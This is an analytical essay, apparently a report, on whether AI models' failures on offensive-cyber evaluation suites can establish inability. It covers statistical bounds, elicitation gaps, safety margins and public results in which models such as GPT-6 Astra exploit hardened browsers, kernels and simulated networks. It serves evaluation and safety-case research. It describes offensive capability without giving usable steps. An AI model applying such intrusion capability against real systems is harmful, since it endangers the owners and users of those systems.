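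Volunteers in an experiment may not have a real attacker's motives or constraints. Someone paid by the hour to attempt a puzzle may give up sooner than a criminal would, which would make the human baseline too low and the model look strong by comparison. Having experts estimate the baseline instead costs less, but then the pass mark is also a matter of opinion.

Small suites also make the comparison imprecise. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of a 20-challenge suite and the model solves six challenges, or 30%. If the challenges are independent, a standard 95% interval for the model's success rate runs from about 15% to 52%, so its true rate could easily be above the apprentices' 40%. Comparing the model and the apprentices challenge by challenge would narrow this uncertainty, though probably not enough to show which is better.

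The apprentices and the model may also solve different challenges. If the 40% that the apprentices solve are all simple web flaws, and the 30% that the model solves include several memory errors that no apprentice can exploit, the model offers them a new capability despite its lower score.

A more basic objection is that tiers of skill don't measure volume. A thousand copies of a model slightly less skilled than an apprentice could run at once and together do a lot of damage. Goemans and colleagues recognise that their definition of uplift leaves out larger and more frequent attacks, and they call for a broader one. Until evaluators have a broader definition, a model that scores below the apprentice has passed only a test of skill. Barrett and colleagues warn about the related mistake of using "uplift" strictly in one part of a safety case and more loosely in another.

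### What zero successes allow

If a model has failed every challenge, and the premises about full ability and the pass mark both hold, we can use textbook statistics to calculate how high its success rate on unseen challenges might still be. The calculations below illustrate how much evidence failing every challenge provides, but they are not a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how many patients they studied. No formula answers the first question, which corresponds to whether the model showed its full ability, but the second has an exact answer.

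If a model solves each challenge with probability *p*, and the challenges are independent, it fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to a small probability α and solve for *p*, which gives the upper bound:

*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

Setting α to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is about 14% when a model fails all 20 challenges. A model with a true success rate of 14% would do this about one time in twenty, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with 20 failures. Lower rates remain plausible, including the 10% in the threshold from Gekker and colleagues. A bound of 3% requires about 100 straight failures, and a bound of 1% requires about 300.

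The exact figure varies slightly by method. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two other intervals for small tests, and for 20 failures both give a two-sided 95% interval with an upper end of about 16%. The choice of method matters far less than whether the challenges are independent.

If the 20 challenges are really five groups of four near-copies, the model has in effect failed five challenges, and the bound rises to about 45%. Most suites fall somewhere between these extremes, and a model that fails everything provides no information about where. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, met this difficulty when 2,424 children received 10,249 dental treatments without a single related side effect. A child who tolerates one treatment may be likely to tolerate the next, but with no side effects at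 all, the researchers could not estimate how strongly one child's results were related. They therefore calculated the bound for several assumed correlations. The same approach gives these results for 20 failed challenges:

| Correlation within each group of four | Equivalent independent challenges | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 20 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 31% |
| 1 (near-copies) | 5 | 45% |

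Evaluators could estimate the correlation from stronger models that solve some of the challenges, if they assume that the weaker model's failures follow a similar pattern. The standard correction for clusters won't solve the problem, because Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are also unreliable when there is little data.

All these figures assume that the challenges are a random sample from what Miller calls an unseen "super-population" of questions. But builders of cyber suites have to choose from flaws that people have already found, that the builders can reproduce and that a program can grade. The model's true success rate could be above the bound if these flaws are harder for it than the ones attackers would use, while the bound is higher than it needs to be if they are easier. Adding more challenges chosen in the same way would tighten the bound without reducing this bias.

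Even a correct bound can be too reassuring, because attackers can try many targets. A model that succeeds against 1% of independent targets has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 (1 − 0.99^100). To be 95% confident that this chance is below 10%, an evaluator would need to see the model fail about 2,800 independent, randomly chosen challenges without a success, far more than any hand-built suite contains. Real targets often run the same software, so their outcomes are related. This makes at least one success less likely, but one success may open many targets.

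Whether this matters depends on the threshold. If one successful intrusion would be a catastrophe, counting failures on a suite of realistic size can't establish inability. If the danger is a model that can reliably break into many hardened systems, a bound of 14% may be low enough, provided the suite represents those systems.

### Whether tests give only a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reject the inference more generally. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that tests can show that a model has at least a certain ability but can't show that it has no more. A model that fails might succeed with further training, better software or a new way of using it, and evaluators have no principled way to know when they have reached the limit. In one case the paper cites, new supporting software raised a model's success rate on a set of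 memory errors from 5% to 71%.

They add that models can learn during a task from what they read and try. A model that has most of the skills for an attack might learn the rest during it, and a model that narrowly fails at every part might improve enough to complete them all. They don't think more thorough testing of the current kind would remove these limits.

Later work mostly agrees about the state of the field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers who would benefit from being able to rule one out, reported in 2026 that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of evaluations would. Both statements are about present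 methods, so they are weaker than the claim that behavioural tests can never rule out a capability.

Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they say that tests don't provide strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the tests would miss a capable model. Suppose evaluators initially think a model is equally likely to have or lack the capability, and that a model without it would always fail. A failure then lowers the probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 5% if the tests miss one capable model in twenty, but only to 33% if they miss half. The disagreement is over the miss rate, and the sceptics are right that nobody has measured it well for the most dangerous capabilities.

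They also concede that evaluators can judge whether people could misuse a model without finding the limit of its ability, as long as they are better than the attackers at bringing that ability out. It is plausible that evaluators are better at this than amateurs, but much less plausible that they are better than states, whose skill is partly secret. A state might not bother to extract hidden abilities from a model that is no better than its own staff, but it would have good reason to try if the model could exceed them or do the same work at far greater scale. The full-ability premise is therefore weakest when states use models this capable, which are the cases that matter most for cyber misuse.

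### Safety margins

The inference is most defensible when evaluators assume that tests understate ability and leave room for the error. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to protect against improvements that evaluators can't see and training data that they don't have. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 40% of a suite, and evaluators believe that attackers could at most double its measured score. A score of 10% then leaves a comfortable margin, because attackers could raise it only to 20%, but a score of 25% could rise to 50%.

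In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which its staff helped to write, the AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the argument good for models with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, a small error in elicitation, the choice of challenges or the threshold itself could change the conclusion. Developers with several tiers of threshold apply the same idea when they add safeguards at a lower tier, well before a model reaches the level they consider intolerable.

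How wide the margin should be depends on how much attackers could improve on the measured score. A gain from 5% to 71% is about fourteenfold, and if attackers could achieve that, a measured score of 3% would already be too high in the example above. Gains this large are less likely when evaluators have already supplied good tools and a large budget, so careful elicitation allows a narrower margin. But evaluators still have to base the margin on experience with earlier models and techniques, and it could be wrong for the next ones.

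Margins are even less certain when developers use results from current models to judge future ones. Some rely on a "safety buffer", the hope that a model will show weaker warning signs before it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee this gap, because the warning signs and the dangerous ability might appear together, or both might appear between two rounds of testing. A margin for a finished model is easier to defend because evaluators can keep testing it.

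A margin also doesn't protect against a false premise, such as the claim that the suite covers the relevant attacks. Doubts about separate premises quickly reduce confidence in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a novel attack and take its model offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in that claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. With less demanding example figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three claims that rest directly on evidence, confidence in the overall claim fell to about 20%.

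The argument from failing a suite is shorter, but the same arithmetic applies. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the four premises and the premises are independent, the probability that all four are true is about 66%. If they are related, it could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. This is the probability that the argument is sound, and the model may lack the capability even if a premise is false. But a decision maker who hears "90% sure" four times could easily be too confident in the argument.

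Barrett and colleagues suggest that several lines of argument for the same claim might help, though they would have to be truly different. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reassesses a safety case based on one from Google DeepMind and finds two inability claims that rest on the same kind of proxy test, so a flaw in the method would undermine both. It also concludes that many of the defeaters would be fatal to a case that relied on inability alone, but are less serious in one that relies mainly on safeguards.

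How much certainty a developer needs depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors set the standard of evidence according to how severe and reversible an error would be, and what the alternatives are. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions for outside experts to review, and that no one draw conclusions beyond the specific tests if those assumptions lack justification. Both proposals demand more of a developer that publishes a model's weights than of one that offers the model through its own servers, because only the latter can withdraw the model when someone finds a better way to elicit its abilities. A developer that publishes the weights therefore needs a margin wide enough for techniques that people will invent for as long as the model is in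 use.

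## Public results that test the argument

The clearest test of the argument would be to give a model that failed a suite to capable attackers and see what they achieved. No developer has published such a test. Some public results are similar, because evaluators retested the same model with better tools, against different targets or on newer flaws.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

The oldest of these results concerns the premise that evaluators brought out the model's full ability. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a suite from Meta, asked language models to exploit programs of about 100 lines each. Some tests involved SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and others involved memory errors. A generator wrote most of the programs at random so that models could not have memorised them. It also produced an input that triggered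 the flaw in each one, so low scores on these programs couldn't be explained by impossible challenges.

Most models did not fully solve the tests. The best score was 0.05 out of 1 on basic buffer overflows, where the model had to write past the end of a block of memory to change a value stored nearby. The best score on a more advanced set of memory errors was 0.24. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that more research was needed before models could write exploits on their own.

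Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, ran models on the same tests with a system called Naptime. Meta had queried its models with default settings. Naptime gave them a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and an automatic check on their answers. The best scores rose to 1.00 on buffer overflows and 0.76 on the advanced set. Part of the gain came from retries, because the best scores counted a test as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the buffer overflow score was 0.71, and Barnett and Thiergart use this figure when they cite a rise from 5% to 71%.

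The tests had not changed and the models were of much the same generation, so most of the difference must have come from the tools and the extra attempts. Reading 0.05 as proof of inability would have been wrong even for models that already existed. Meta's researchers did not draw that conclusion. They deliberately tested models without specialised supporting software, and their result was accurate for models used that way.

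They were probably too optimistic in writing that a model that reliably solved the tests would have made a "significant breakthrough" in exploiting vulnerabilities. Naptime reached full marks on one group of tests within two months, but SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research* described the achievement as basic. A 100-line program doesn't test whether a model can navigate a large codebase, so passing or failing the suite was a poor guide to how a model would perform on real software.

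Some of the skill did carry over. In November 2024, Willison (2024) reported that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a widely used database, early enough for the developers to fix it before release. That was only one flaw, and Big Sleep looked for variants of flaws that people had already reported, which is easier than starting from nothing. Two years later, OpenAI's pipeline found 948 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel in a single run. OpenAI has stopped using CVE-Bench and its internal CTF challenges to assess cyber capability because its models solve too many of the tasks.

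### The Elite challenges and OpenAI's hardened targets

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges but none of the seven in the Elite band, and Irregular reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported in the same month that Astra had built working exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These findings look contradictory, but the tests differed in almost every respect that could affect the result:

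| | Irregular's FrontierCyber | OpenAI's expert-led assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 226 challenges on current software and devices | Several long evaluations, with results published for a browser and an operating-system kernel |
| Internet access | None | Web access |
| Source code | Varied; on one phone, the model had to reverse-engineer system components | Provided |
| Agent | One set-up for the whole suite, details unpublished | OpenAI's own coding software at its "Ultra" reasoning setting, with up to 64 subagents |
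| Time | Unpublished | 41 hours for the browser; up to 12 for the kernel |
| Human help | None reported | Supervision for safety and validation only |

OpenAI barred its experts from giving the model ideas or steering its research, so the difference probably doesn't come from human skill. The 64 subagents are a more likely cause, because they let one run pursue many lines of research at once, which is valuable when most lead nowhere. Web access may also have helped by providing research on similar flaws and on the target's defences, though it can't provide an unpublished zero-day.

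The word "hardened" can also mean different things. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra used a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked page from reaching the rest of the computer. In OpenAI's test, Astra also escaped the sandbox and, according to OpenAI, could run commands on the computer once the browser had opened a web page file. Irregular has not published what makes a target "fully hardened", and the term could mean stricter settings than a browser's defaults.

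OpenAI's experts also had trouble with this. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the browser build it had exploited lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. If the experts had not checked, OpenAI would have reported a success against a weaker target than it intended.

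The kernel result has a smaller ambiguity. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra combined several flaws to gain full control of the system, but according to the system card, published two days later, Astra found several flaws and used one to finish the exploit. Scoring systems such as SOLVE rate a chain of flaws as harder than one, so the two accounts imply different levels of difficulty.

The Elite result is weak evidence of inability even without OpenAI's findings. If the seven challenges were independent and a random sample of very hard targets, seven failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%. They were neither, since Irregular chose them and predicted their difficulty without knowing whether a solution existed. A developer who relied on the Elite band alone might have argued that Astra could not break into well-defended systems. About 41 hours of work on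 one browser would have refuted that argument, which wrongly assumes that the tests showed the model's full ability and represented every hardened target.

OpenAI's results, by contrast, show that Astra can defeat some hardened systems but not how many, because OpenAI mentions "several" evaluations, describes two and doesn't say whether any failed. The Critical threshold requires success against "many" such systems. FrontierCyber is more informative about how often Astra succeeds, because it reports both successes and failures across a large set of targets. Together, the two tests suggest that Astra can break into at least a few hardened systems if it has source code and plenty of time, but how much further its ability extends is still unclear.

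### ExploitBench and its newer version

ExploitBench tests whether success carries over to unseen challenges of one type. It contains 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. Graders award up to 16 marks for progress, and a model that runs its own code in any of five attempts gets all 16. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, so it must have fully exploited all 41 flaws at least once.

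To limit contamination, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. The system card shows the results only as a chart, but the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the scores:

| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 41 flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| June to August 2026, 20 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

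Memory may not explain all of Astra's fall from 100% to 39%, because the two versions don't seem to use the same measure. The newer score is probably an average over repeated attempts. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running code on the target, and 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which can't be a count of flaws that Astra exploited at least once. If Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five attempts. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the rest, the figure would stay at 39%. Astra's newer score could therefore be almost anywhere between 39% and 92% on the original version's measure.

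The newer test is also harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. It requires models to attack official Chrome releases as well as V8, while the original uses only the V8 engine. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's rules, so a score of 100% may be impossible.

Sol's scores support this reading. Sol kept only 7% of its original score on the newer flaws, while Astra kept 39%. If Astra's score had fallen mainly because it had memorised the old challenges, Sol's should have fallen less than Astra's. Sol may have memorised some of them too, and it received partial credit on the original version that it may not have received on the new one. Still, greater difficulty and stricter scoring probably explain much of the drop for both models.

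Sol's 5.5% was partly a result of the test setup. OpenAI had limited each run to 300 turns, and Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. One setting therefore halved Sol's measured ability, even though OpenAI's own staff ran the test and Naptime had shown more than two years earlier how much such choices matter. The effect was much smaller than Naptime's, but a developer with a pass mark of 10% would have reached opposite conclusions from the two figures.

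Astra's success carried over to flaws that it could not have read about in training, though no one could have predicted the rate from the original score. During the test it also found two unreported flaws and used them in its exploits. The test covered only 20 flaws, so the standard error on Astra's 39% rate could be as large as 11 points, and its rate for recent V8 flaws in general is uncertain.

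The newer version also shows that scores on a saturated suite can greatly understate the difference between two models. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the original ExploitBench, but more than three times as high on the newer flaws, even using Sol's better result.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model, with seven completions in ten attempts.

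AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started with access to the network but no accounts on the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research computers. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the range and that AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time.

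Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure capability and don't show whether the public versions would carry out the same tasks.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures. Evaluators who set short time limits to save money could easily have concluded that the model was unreliable at this task, or incapable of it.

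Several features of the range made the models' task easier than a real attack:

- Automated security software ran on the machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alerts.
- A faulty router setting let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
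- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The missing defenders matter most to anyone applying the result to a real company. A model that experiments on a network for 15 hours or more may set off many alerts, and Zero Energy doesn't show whether a security team would have caught it. AISI also notes that the range had no cloud services, no real users and none of the outdated systems that most companies have. Outdated systems would probably have made the attack easier.

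The router error let the models skip a stage that AISI had meant to test, which weakens the claim that they defeated the network as designed. If Sol ran on the same faulty network, it failed even though it could have skipped that stage, so its failure is slightly better evidence of inability than AISI intended.

Like FrontierCyber's challenges, a range with no planted route may have no solution. Sol's failures became informative only after the two Astra models succeeded, which showed that a solution existed. Nobody has yet shown that the network could be defeated without the router error.

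Sol's results also cast doubt on whether success on one range predicts success on another. Sol had the best record on The Last Ones but never completed Zero Energy. This is not surprising, because The Last Ones contains a chain of known weaknesses for the model to find, while Zero Energy required original security research. A suite made only of ranges like The Last Ones would have given Sol a high score but provided little evidence of how it performs against better-defended networks.

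For a developer planning its next release, the more important comparison is between Sol and its successors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, about two months after publishing Sol's evaluation results. The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero with Sol to 100% with Astra. Sol's failures may have described Sol accurately, but they didn't indicate that the next model would succeed every time. Results can also differ between versions of one model. A later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

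These jumps support Barnett and Thiergart's objection to relying on early warning signs as a "safety buffer". A single pass-or-fail objective is especially unlikely to give a warning, because it doesn't measure partial progress. In this case, a developer that looked at several suites still had reason to expect trouble from the next model, because Sol had completed The Last Ones in most attempts and averaged 27% on Irregular's long scenarios.

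AISI's runs are also much stronger evidence about Zero Energy than about networks in general. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. But all 12 runs repeated one challenge, and a different hardened network might contain no flaw that the model could find.

### Where results did predict performance elsewhere

Other published results give more support to the idea that suites measure something general. In the spring of 2026, AISI tested models on a set of narrow tasks as well as on its ranges. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two models that scored highest on these short tasks in reverse engineering, web attacks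 and cryptography were also the only ones that had completed the long attack in The Last Ones.

A model that solved about half of the expert tasks had never completed the range, while one that solved about 70% completed it in two or three attempts out of ten. The size of this difference could not be predicted from the expert task scores. Long attacks magnify small differences in skill because a model has to get through every step. A model with a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps, and no retries, would complete them all about 19% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to about 3%.

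Evaluators who extrapolate from narrow tasks to long attacks can also overestimate the danger a model poses. In AISI's tests of open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, a long attack.

The largest set of matching results compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra. Their scores from OpenAI, Irregular and AISI include several tests of quite different skills:

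| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Finding flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | Building exploits for known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Reverse engineering compiled programs | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| CyScenarioBench | Long attacks on simulated networks | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Attacks on real systems | 15% | 38% |
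| Sandbox Bench | Escaping software that confines programs, and related flaws | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| Zero Energy | Attacking a hardened network | 0% | 100% |

Astra did better than Sol on every test, including SRE-Bench, which uses privately written programs to keep its challenges out of training data. An evaluator who had seen any one result could have guessed which model would do better on the other tests, but the size of the gap was much harder to predict. Astra scored only 8% higher on SEC-Bench Pro but ten times as high on Sandbox Bench. The SEC-Bench Pro gap was small partly because a model that already scores 79% has little room to improve, but a developer that had only that result would have seen Astra as a modest update.

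Predictions are less reliable across companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70% on the original ExploitBench, close to Sol's 78.5%, but 12.5% on SRE-Bench, where Sol scored 55.9%. Opus 5 may be weak at reverse engineering, or OpenAI's test set-up or Anthropic's safeguards may have lowered its score. Whatever the reason, two models with similar skill at exploiting known browser flaws scored very differently on compiled programs.

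Nearly all of these cases show that models with high scores on one test also have high scores on others. The inability argument depends on low scores predicting failure elsewhere, and there is less public evidence for that. The best example comes from AISI, where the models with weaker results on expert tasks had also never completed The Last Ones. Sol is a counterexample. It solved one of Sandbox Bench's 22 challenges and 5.5% of the newer ExploitBench, scores that a developer might have cited as evidence that it was weak against well-defended software. Yet in July it had found and exploited 166 flaws in the Linux kernel, in a search that cost more than half a million dollars.
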